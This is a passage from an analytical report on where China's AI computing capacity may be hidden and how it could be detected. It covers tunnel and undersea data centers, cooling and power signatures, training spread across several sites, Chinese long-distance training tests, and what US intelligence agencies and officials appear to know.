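The tunnels' original design suggests an upper limit on their AI computing capacity. The 864 ordinary servers in Microsoft's undersea test capsule, Project Natick, drew 240 kilowatts, or about 0.28 kilowatts each. At that rate, the tunnels' 50,000 servers would need 14 megawatts. If Tencent replaced them all with H100s and kept the same power supply, the tunnels could run about 10,000 chips. That would be a useful training cluster, but it would have only about an eighth of Horinger's computing capacity.

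Foxconn bored a wind tunnel through a hill outside Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, to cool 12 containers of servers, according to Manufacturing Digital's *How Apple Manufacturer Foxconn Plans to Go Green*. Digitimes reports that each container could hold 504 servers and that the site needed no extra air conditioning. Because the tunnel is open to let wind through, it gives little protection against attack.

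Huawei also planned a cave site at Gui'an, but in 2018 state television showed only a hill with no visible construction. Huawei's largest data center is now in Gui'an, and it is above ground. *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), an AFP story published by The Star, describes it as a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower.

The undersea sites are much smaller. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025), the Hainan site had over 675 petaflops in mid-2025. At 16-bit precision, that would equal about 675 H100s. Its early customers were the island's free-trade port and telecom operators, and cloud and AI firms followed, according to MERICS's *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*. The plan is for 100 modules totaling 2 exaflops,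 equivalent to only about 2,000 H100s.

Reports about Shanghai's underwater data center confuse planned and installed capacity, as reports about data centers on land often do. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* describes a 24-megawatt facility in full operation. Zhang (2026), in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, says only a 2.3-megawatt first phase is running. Construction of the second phase had not begun in June, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* reports a design with 396 to 792 "AI-capable" servers. If each had eight H100s, even 396 servers would need about 4.4 megawatts, more than the first phase's 2.3, so most of the servers must be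 less powerful than that. The site is easy to see because its power equipment stands on a steel platform 32 metres high.

No public evidence shows large numbers of AI chips at any of these sites. Tencent's tunnels are the only site where it would be reasonable to suspect them.

### Getting rid of the heat

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An underground data center that draws 100 megawatts must get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. If water carries the heat away, the flow it needs is:

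Flow (m³ per second) = heat (watts) ÷ (4.18 million × temperature rise in °C)

The 4.18 million is the number of joules that warm a cubic metre of water by one degree.

| Temperature rise | Water needed for 100 MW |
|---|---|
| 5°C | 4.8 m³ per second |
| 10°C | 2.4 m³ per second |
| 20°C | 1.2 m³ per second |

If the cooling water warmed by 10°C, the site would need enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes. A river or a large lake could supply that, but a sealed underground reservoir could not do so for long. A million cubic metres of water, or 400 Olympic pools, would warm by 20°C in less than ten days, and the surrounding rock would conduct heat away too slowly to help much.

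Evaporative cooling needs far less water, about 0.04 cubic metres per second, because turning water into vapour absorbs a lot of heat. But the facility has to vent the vapour outside, where it forms a visible plume in cold weather.

Air carries much less heat than the same volume of water. Removing 100 megawatts with air that warms by 10°C takes about 8,300 cubic metres of air per second. Tencent's five entrances are each about 15 metres high. If they are also 15 metres wide, and half their area is used for intake and half for exhaust, the air would have to move at over 50 kilometres an hour. At the estimated 14 megawatts, it would move at about 7 kilometres an hour. Cool mountain air therefore suits a data vault, but a large training cluster in the same tunnels would need water cooling or much bigger openings.

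### What rock hides

Building underground prevents analysts from estimating a data center's size by the usual method of counting its cooling fans. It does much less to hide the site's connections to the outside world.

| Sign | Does rock hide it? | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the computer halls | Yes | Entrances and an access road |
| Number of cooling units | Yes, if water carries the heat out | Water intakes and outlets, or large vents for air |
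| Waste heat | No | Warm water, warm air or vapour, perhaps some distance away |
| Power supply | No | A high-voltage line and a substation |
| Backup generators | Partly | Exhausts, air intakes and fuel deliveries |
| Fibre connection | Yes, but it is usually buried anyway | Very little |
| Digging | No, while it lasts | Broken rock and heavy traffic |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find ordinary data centers above about 10 megawatts. They can't rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that active concealment has had little study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that inspectors would struggle with underwater or otherwise hidden sites with strong security.

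Waste heat can still help reveal a site, though the site can dilute it in a river. Releasing 100 megawatts of heat into a river that carries 100 cubic metres per second would warm it by only about 0.24°C once the water had mixed. The water near the outlet would be warmer, but many factories and power stations also discharge warm water. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant generates about 5,900 megawatts of electricity and releases its heat at one point on the surface.

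The power connection is harder to disguise. A site could generate its own electricity, but a 50%-efficient gas plant would release another 100 megawatts of heat and need a constant supply of fuel. Or it could draw power through a larger user's electricity meter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) counts a site as a possible host only if its average load is more than five times that of the hidden computers. By that rule, 100 megawatts of hidden computing would need a host that uses over 500 megawatts, such as a very large aluminium smelter. Even China has few such places, so a rival could examine them one by one. By contrast, someone could hide a group of 16 chips at any of about 235,000 sites in the United States.

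An underground site may be easiest to detect while it is being dug. If each of the two floors in Tencent's tunnels is about 7.5 metres high, digging new tunnels with 30,000 square metres of floor space would mean removing some 225,000 cubic metres of solid rock, or more than 20,000 lorry loads once it was broken up. Using natural caves would reduce the amount of digging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that geophysical sensing can already detect underground construction, and intelligence agencies have long looked for buried nuclear plants.

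Excavated rock looks much the same whatever the tunnel is for. Zhang writes in *Small and Close or Big and Far Away* that roads and high-speed railways tunnel through Guizhou's mountains for thousands of miles. The industry that builds these tunnels can also dig data centers, and an engineer from a Guizhou transport-planning institute worked on Tencent's. These are civilian links, and public evidence connecting China's military tunnelling with AI computing is very thin. A military site might have no advertisements, customers or contractors' brochures, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none exists.

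### Training under the sea

Seawater can cool a data center and makes its heat hard to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, fill 75 to 100 capsules, and cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Under conservative assumptions, a current of 0.17 metres per second, slower than most coastal currents, would keep surface warming below 0.3°C, which is within natural variation.

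Repairs are the main obstacle to training large models in underwater capsules. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Some failures can be fixed remotely, but a technician must fix loose or dirty network connections by hand, and with current designs an operator must raise the whole capsule to reach them. Microsoft's capsule had a very low failure rate, but it ran ordinary servers that could keep working when another server failed.

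Building the cluster would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could more easily hide computing underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

### Cost and delay

A mountain site is more practical because technicians can walk in. Floor space is not the main constraint. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 2,000 square metres for a 10-megawatt data center, so Tencent's 30,000 square metres could hold about 150 megawatts, close to Horinger's 170. Tencent would need roughly ten times the power in the original design and a different cooling method, and pipes and transformers would take up some of the floor.

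Cost would probably not stop a determined government from building underground, because the chips cost much more than the building. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. The Shanghai undersea project costs about $226 million for a planned 24 megawatts, or $9.4 million per megawatt. It is unclear whether that figure includes servers, but it suggests that even a structure that is very difficult to build can cost far less than the chips inside. If burying Horinger had added $9.4 million per megawatt, the campus would have cost about a quarter more.

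That is only an illustration, since accounts of Tencent's tunnels don't say what they cost to dig. Miller (2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*) says that underground data centers are expensive and that most reuse existing caves, mines or shelters. Natural caves and old mines rarely have a 100-megawatt power line and a river nearby, so reusing one could save on digging but raise other costs.

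Delay may be the greater drawback. Chinese builders can finish a 100-megawatt data center above ground in less than a year, and new generations of AI chips arrive every 12 to 18 months. If building underground added two years, a company that waited for the tunnels would fall well behind its competitors. It could use its chips above ground in the meantime and move them later, but a rival might see them before the move.

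Even a finished tunnel would protect the chips better than the training run, because a bomb that could not reach the computer halls could still cut the power line or wreck the cooling outlet. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists hardened underground data centers among the reasons sabotage might fail to stop a rival's AI programme, but adds that they would take a lot of time, effort and money.

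Chinese companies are currently building large AI data centers above ground. Envision (2026), for example, advertises its Ulanqab campus as having the world's largest single AI data center building. Secretly building a one-gigawatt campus underground is implausible because it would need about 200,000 square metres of floor, nearly seven times the area of Tencent's tunnels, and 24 cubic metres of cooling water per second if the water warms by 10°C.

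A buried site of 50 to 100 megawatts is much more plausible, and could be enough for serious training. A run with twenty times as many chips as DeepSeek-V3's would need a little under 60 megawatts if each chip used as much power as an H100. China has the skills to build a site that size, but no public evidence shows that it has built one for AI.

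## Training one model across several sites

Spreading a frontier run over several ordinary buildings can make it harder to find, as burying the chips can, and it needs no tunnels. Engineers are developing multi-site training mainly because a grid may be unable to supply several gigawatts in one place and many owners have too few good chips at any one site. How well it works depends mostly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

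### Why developers prefer one campus

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, a list of how every weight in the model should change. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. No group can start the next step until this is done, so one slow group delays all the others.

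Suppose two data centers share the training of a model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights):

1. Each number in the gradient takes up 2 bytes, or 16 bits.
2. A trillion of them come to 16 terabits, which each site has to send to the other.
3. On a link that carries 1 terabit per second, this takes 16 seconds.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps. Over two months, that is roughly 20 seconds a step. A 16-second wait after every step would make such a run 80% longer.

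Taking fewer, larger steps helps only up to a point. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch barely improves the update, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

Distance matters little here, because a signal in optical fibre covers 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds. It matters much more for tensor parallelism, which splits a single calculation between chips. This method needs responses within microseconds, according to *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. A signal travels only 200 metres in a microsecond, so developers keep this traffic inside one data center, and often inside one server.

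### Buying more bandwidth

The most direct solution is a faster link. According to Epoch AI, standard equipment can send about 51 terabits per second over one pair of fibres, which would cut the 16 seconds to 0.3. A typical cable contains 144 pairs.

Epoch AI analyzed a far more demanding case, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about 5 seconds. With links of 6,000 terabits per second between neighbouring sites, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if computation paused during each exchange, this would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers, excluding chips.

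This design exists only on paper, and Epoch AI doesn't expect companies to choose it if they can avoid it. Linked sites need more permits and more complicated software, and they have more connections that can fail. Epoch AI expects developers to keep building single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link sites for runs above 10 gigawatts.

Google has already trained frontier models in more than one building. It split the training of Gemini 2.5 between buildings close together, and Epoch AI suspects there were two to four. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google also trained the first Gemini in several data centers, though it is unclear how many or how far apart. There is less evidence about training over longer distances. Nvidia tested it in May 2025 with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

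Microsoft wants to link large AI data centers in different regions so that they can train one model together, and its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin may become part of this network. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. Deals of that size suggest that the plan is more than an experiment, but they don't show that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a particular frontier model this way.

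### Exchanging data less often

The alternative is to let the sites work alone for longer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (for "Distributed Low-Communication"), in 2023. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy separately for, say, 100 steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start.
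4. The sites average these movements, use the average to update the shared model, and begin again.

With one exchange every 100 steps, the 16-second transfer averages 0.16 seconds a step. The original method still made the sites stop training while they exchanged the whole model. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. If each step takes 20 seconds, the sites have 2,000 seconds to send 16 terabits, so a link of 8 gigabits per second is enough.

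The model loses some quality because its copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that the DiLoCo team found only a small loss with up to 500 steps between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites. In later experiments, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect on quality as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

Google's newest version removes most of the remaining waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner trains at its own speed and sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer. The syncer can update a fragment once a single learner has sent it, though it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down misses some updates,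 but it can copy the current model from another learner when it returns.

The main experiments used eight learners and exchanged each fragment every 24 steps. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks as models trained in the ordinary way. The team then simulated training on 1.2 million chips, with each chip failing once a year. The eight learners spent 88% of the available time on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary training using software that regroups the working chips after a failure.

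*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can often provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

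These results look better than the earlier 1.5-fold penalty, perhaps partly because Google changed how the system averages the updates. But average benchmark scores are coarse, so a moderate loss of training efficiency might hardly change them.

The experiments are also tiny by frontier standards. The longest one described in detail trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is roughly 1% of what DeepSeek-V3 needed and less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Google had about a thousand real chips and only simulated the 1.2 million.

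Volunteer projects that train over the public internet are small too. Epoch AI estimates that, as of the end of 2025, their largest completed runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. The compute used by such projects has been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

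The publicly known frontier-sized runs used fast links, probably over short distances, while the long-distance runs on slow links have been small. Google's results give no sign that the low-communication method stops working at larger sizes, and Douillard and colleagues report that it compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Still, a developer about to commit tens of thousands of chips for months would want a much larger test first.

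### Reinforcement learning is easier to divide

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is the hardest kind of training to spread across sites. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training chips adjust the weights to favour the better attempts. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, so any site with a recent copy of the model can do it, even if that copy is several updates old.

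*TensorHub* (2026) describes a working example with Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. One data center had chips suited to training, and a second had chips suited to inference. At first, every chip in the second data center waited 7.8 seconds for each new set of weights because they all shared one connection. The designers then had one pair of chips fetch the weights and pass them to the others. Only that pair waited for the long-distance transfer, and the wait fell to 2.5 seconds.

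In reinforcement learning, generating attempts usually takes more chip time than learning from them. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project with a 32-billion-parameter model, the chips that generated attempts supplied four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. Much of a frontier model's training could therefore happen at sites that look like inference sites. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus, which presumably has H20s, might be quite good for this.

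### Chinese long-distance tests

China's telecom companies and research institutes have run several tests over longer distances than Google's nearby buildings:

| Who ran the test | Distance | Chips | Model size | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom and Huawei | 120 km | 1,024 | 175 billion | About 97% |
| China Telecom | 500 km of fibre, in a loop | 1,024 | 177 billion | 97–99% |
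| Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom | 1,500 km | – | Over 100 billion | – |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 2,000 km of fibre | 24 | 101 billion | 89–98% |

The strongest evidence is the 120 km test, because it used a substantial cluster and two data centers that were actually that far apart. In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that distance reduced performance by 3%. They changed the order in which chips exchange data, limited how much each server could send, and gave the most urgent packets priority. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*, which seems to describe the same cluster, gives the model's size and reports performance above 95% of a single site's.

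The 500 km test is less impressive than it sounds because the data centers weren't 500 km apart. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, a company announcement, describes a fibre loop between Beijing and neighbouring Tianjin, which gives a realistic signal delay. The link carried 3.2 terabits per second, enough to send the model's whole gradient in about 0.9 seconds, or a trillion-parameter model's in 5 seconds.

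China Unicom's part in the 1,500 km test is harder to assess. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) reports that a system called DeepLink connected data centers in two Chinese cities to train a model with over 100 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues credit what appears to be the same test to Shanghai AI Laboratory and the two telecom companies, and say it used different makes of chip. They also complain that organisations announce such tests but disclose very few details.

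Their own white paper describes the 2,000 km test in unusual detail. The test used pipeline parallelism, which places different layers of the model at different sites. The first site processes some text through the early layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, which continues the processing. The second site later sends corrections back. *CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible way to divide training between data centers.

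Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on 24 Nvidia H20s, first in one cluster and then in two:

| Setup | Time per step, one cluster | Time per step, two clusters | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.75% |
| Sending data while calculating | 60.7 s (basic method) | 64.4 s | 94.26% |
| About four times as much text per step | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 97.95% |

Efficiency rose in the last row because the clusters did more work in each step, so they spent a smaller share of the time waiting. When the researchers sent other traffic over the same link, a step in the basic two-cluster setup took 171 seconds. Reserving capacity for the training data cut this to 70 seconds. When they limited the link to 0.4 gigabits per second, a step took 185 seconds.

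The test shows that the method works on 24 chips, but not whether it works at frontier scale. The chips processed about 8,000 tokens a second, so they would need more than half a century to get through DeepSeek-V3's training data. DeepSeek's own run processed nearly 3 million tokens a second, about 350 times as many, and a pipeline link has to carry intermediate results for every token. If each token needed 7,000 numbers of 2 bytes, the link would have to carry over 300 gigabits per second in each direction. China Telecom's 3.2-terabit link could handle that easily, but a 0.4-gigabit connection couldn't.

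The 2,000 km result is probably the source of the widely repeated claim that computing pooled over that distance could reach 98% of a single data center's efficiency. Liu Yunjie, who heads the Future Network Test Facility project in Nanjing, made the claim to Science and Technology Daily. The facility passed its national inspection in December 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) calls it CENI in English and describes it as a place to test new kinds of network. It has over 55,000 km of optical links in 40 cities, according to the newspaper's story, *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (Jin, 2025). The 98% figure matches the best result in the white paper, which came from three servers' worth of chips.

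Liu also said that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes over 500,000 steps, at about 16 seconds each on the facility. That run would take about three months, but Liu didn't name a model.

The network may be more useful than these small tests suggest. At the opening, engineers demonstrated a channel with a guaranteed 50 gigabits per second. Sending a trillion-parameter gradient over it would take more than five minutes, which is too long to do at every step. Google's newest method sends only 1/24 of the model per step, which requires about 33 gigabits per second if each step takes 20 seconds. In theory, two Chinese sites could therefore already train a trillion-parameter model over such a channel. These papers and announcements describe no Chinese test of that kind.

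These methods can also be used on Huawei's chips. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment at a Beijing university that ran pipeline training between data centers on Huawei's Ascend system. Sending data while the chips were calculating cut the share of time they sat idle by up to 79%.

None of these accounts describes DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance or any other leading Chinese developer training a flagship model across sites far apart. That is only weak evidence that none has, since developers seldom say where they train. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which fits easily in one building. Zhou and colleagues expect developers of large general models to use a single site if they can, and otherwise two or three in the same city with the same kind of chip. They designed their system for ordinary companies that want to adapt an existing model on a few dozen rented chips.

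Their reasons for working on the problem are practical. They describe China's advanced AI chips as scarce, varied, and scattered, partly because local governments have each built their own centers. The need for power is probably a weaker motive than in the United States, since China has long-distance lines that can carry over 10 gigawatts. Telecom companies also have an interest in selling the use of their networks. Nothing in the white paper suggests that anyone wants to spread training across sites to hide it.

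### How this changes the search

Training across several sites could still make the compute much harder to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that governments have found AI training attractive to regulate because it happens in a few large data centers that are easy to detect. A training run spread over several sites does not need a building that stands out.

A training run with twenty times as many chips as DeepSeek-V3's would need just under 60 megawatts. Split evenly across six sites, it would need about 10 megawatts at each, roughly the size below which analysts can no longer reliably find data centers in satellite images. If splitting the run wasted enough compute to require 1.5 times as many chips, each site would need about 15 megawatts. At either size, the sites would look much like dozens of other Chinese data centers, inside and outside the national hubs.

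However, a developer can't split a run across arbitrarily small sites. With DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model and the running totals used to update it, which commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would therefore fill the memory of 200 H100s before training starts. The lots of 200 or 300 smuggled chips that Chinese sellers describe could barely take part in such a run and would add little to it.

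The methods also differ in what happens when a site is lost. The capacities in the table are rough figures for a trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps, assuming that data parallelism may add at most one second to a step.

| How the sites divide the work | What they exchange | Link needed | If one site stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole gradient, every step | 16 terabits per second | All sites stop until the software regroups them |
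| DiLoCo and its successors | Changes to the weights, every 24 to 100 steps | 8–33 gigabits per second | The other sites carry on |
| Pipeline parallelism | Intermediate results for every token | About 300 gigabits per second | The run stops, because some layers are missing |
| Reinforcement learning with separate sites | New weights one way, attempts the other | Depends on how often the weights change | Training slows, or stops if that site updates the weights |

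In Google's tests, Decoupled DiLoCo kept training after losing entire learners. Those tests simulated random hardware failures, which is milder than losing several sites at once. With eight equal sites, losing one would remove an eighth of the computing power, and the run would finish later. The syncer is a possible weak point because every exchange passes through it, but it runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than a learner, so a developer could keep a spare copy elsewhere.

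Using several sites can also create new evidence. Data parallelism over long distances needs dedicated high-capacity fibre, so a company may have to order cable, buy optical switches and get permission to dig. Industry analysts may hear of such contracts, as Patel did of Microsoft's. If one tenant's buildings in three cities have the same cooling, receive the same chips and open in the same month, that may also be a sign that they are meant to work together. But they might equally be copies of a standard design for serving users, as Huawei's similar buildings at Horinger and Wuhu show.

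These signs are weakest for the methods that would help most with concealment. A DiLoCo run can use existing connections, so there may be no new cable to notice. Its sites don't need matching hardware either. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of Google chip, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest before the team added further delays. The model scored about as well as one whose learners all waited for each other. The most distinctive evidence left would be the traffic, tens of gigabits per second between the same few buildings for months. The companies that run the network could see this traffic, but it wouldn't be visible to a satellite.

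## What intelligence agencies may know that outsiders do not

Public sources don't show where about 80% of the AI compute in China is. The US government may know more, since an intelligence agency might be able to watch the traffic between two Chinese data centers, which outside researchers can't do. But its knowledge could still have large gaps. Intelligence agencies have missed large secret projects before, and American officials' statements about Chinese AI range from surprisingly specific to probably wrong.

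### What governments can collect

Government satellites take better pictures than commercial ones. In August 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts judged its resolution to be about 10 centimetres per pixel or better. The best commercial images are about 30 centimetres per pixel. Governments also have radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, and infrared sensors, which measure heat. Money is hardly a constraint on photographing China. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the requested budget for the National Intelligence Program as $81.9 billion. At the lowest commercial price of $15 per square kilometre, photographing the whole country once would cost about $144 million, or less than 0.2% of that budget.

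Heat readings are probably more useful than sharper images, because the chips are indoors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Repeated readings of each building could also distinguish empty halls from busy ones and, less reliably, training from serving, but they can't identify the chips.

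Intercepted communications could answer questions that images can't. A large training run produces leases, delivery schedules, and months of messages between engineers about failed chips. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. Huawei now designs most of China's domestic AI chips, so similar access today could reveal who receives them and where. But Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its security, and outsiders don't know whether the NSA still has any access.

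Intercepts also let an agency start with the staff of eight companies and follow their messages to the buildings, whereas public researchers start with more than a thousand buildings and try to work out who is inside.

Human sources can answer the same questions. A technician knows which chips are in the racks, and a salesperson knows who rents them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will make technical collection cheap and disinformation common. The article also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate.

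The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. The agency's director, William Burns, said in 2023 that it had made progress in rebuilding its network there, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has a source at an AI company.

One advantage intelligence agencies have is access to confidential records. The Commerce Department sees licence applications, and American investigators can demand sales records from chipmakers and customer records from cloud providers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centers also need many other specialised components, so private documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a hidden site. Such records cover the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad far better than they cover Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

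| Question | What a government could add | How much it might help |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI compute does China have? | Licence and sales records; intercepted production figures | A lot for legal imports and Huawei chips, less for smuggled ones |
| Where is it? | Frequent images of whole provinces; radar and heat readings | A lot for big sites, little for small or well-hidden ones |
| What is inside a given building? | Delivery records; intercepted orders; a source on the staff | Possibly decisive, but images alone add little |
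| Who uses it? | Intercepted leases and emails; cloud accounts abroad | Possibly decisive |
| Does it train frontier models? | Engineers' messages; network traffic; months of heat readings | Possibly decisive, but soon out of date |

Images, the main public method, are therefore strongest on the second question. Intercepts and human sources could help most with the last three, where public evidence is weakest.

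### What American officials have said

A February 2026 Reuters story in the Deccan Herald, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, contains the most revealing official statement so far. A senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that the chips were likely in a cluster at the company's data center in Inner Mongolia. That statement roughly answers four of the five questions, which no public source has done for a frontier model trained inside China.

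The official also said the US believed that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its use of American chips, but declined to say how the government knew. Satellite images could not have revealed such a plan. A source inside the company or an intercepted message could have, but officials could also have guessed it.

Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) had already relayed a report two months earlier that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Only the location was new, and it was vague, because Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometres. The official can't have meant DeepSeek's planned gigawatt campus in Ulanqab, which won't begin operating before late 2027, so the chips may be in a rented hall. The official was also anonymous and spoke while Washington was arguing about chip sales to China.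 Even so, the statement is reasonable evidence that the government knows more than the public about at least one leading developer.

The official figure for Huawei's output is far below the public estimate. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". The public estimate is that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. Kessler may have left out chips made with Huawei's stockpile of Taiwanese silicon, which would explain some of the difference. If so, his figure omitted many of the chips that Chinese data centers were installing.

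By December 2025, officials seemed to have a much higher opinion of Huawei. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report about the decision to allow H200 sales. White House officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as an Nvidia system with the latest Blackwell chips. This doesn't contradict Kessler, because a company can build a good system and still make few of them. It also shows that official assessments reach the public selectively, usually when they support a decision.

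The government probably has some numbers that it doesn't publish. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026) reports that Kessler confirmed in July that Chinese firms had bought H200s, but the number remained undisclosed. Kessler's agency licenses those sales, so it should have a good idea of how many were sold. It is less likely to have a count of chips that get around the rules. Three days later, a letter to Kessler from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) quoted reporting that a loophole might be letting "an unknown number" of advanced chips reach Beijing.

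Well-informed outsiders don't know whether a reliable classified estimate of China's total AI compute exists. Zakaria wrote in ChinaTalk only that "we hope" the government maintains a credible estimate. In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, citing the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Citing a public source reveals little about what the agencies know, because a witness in an open hearing couldn't quote a classified figure.

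### What Congress has asked for

Several members of Congress evidently think the government should be reporting more:

- The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require a report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days, then annually for three years. FDD Action (2025), which supports the House version, describes the lack of such a report as a "key gap".
- AIP's *China AI Threat Assessment Act of 2025* (2025) describes a House bill that would order a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI systems. Such an estimate is the intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a subject.
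- A House draft would require the State Department's first detailed assessment of Chinese AI, including a comparison with American systems, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).
- The Senate's intelligence bill would make the Director of National Intelligence analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it.

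These bills are weak evidence that the agencies know little, because an agency could know a great deal about DeepSeek's chips without having written an annual report for Congress. But the bills suggest that whatever the agencies know isn't regularly reaching the people who make export policy.

Agencies may also fail to share evidence with each other. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House intelligence bill is meant to improve how the 18 agencies share information from public sources. Similar reforms were proposed the year before but left out of the final law.

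What the agencies know also depends on their priorities. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), has urged the Defense Department and the NSA to start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures against Chinese AI. He also thinks it has been decades since the United States organised itself to steal technological secrets. If he is right, the agencies may have excellent satellites but few people who know what to look for in a training cluster.

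### Chips that report their location

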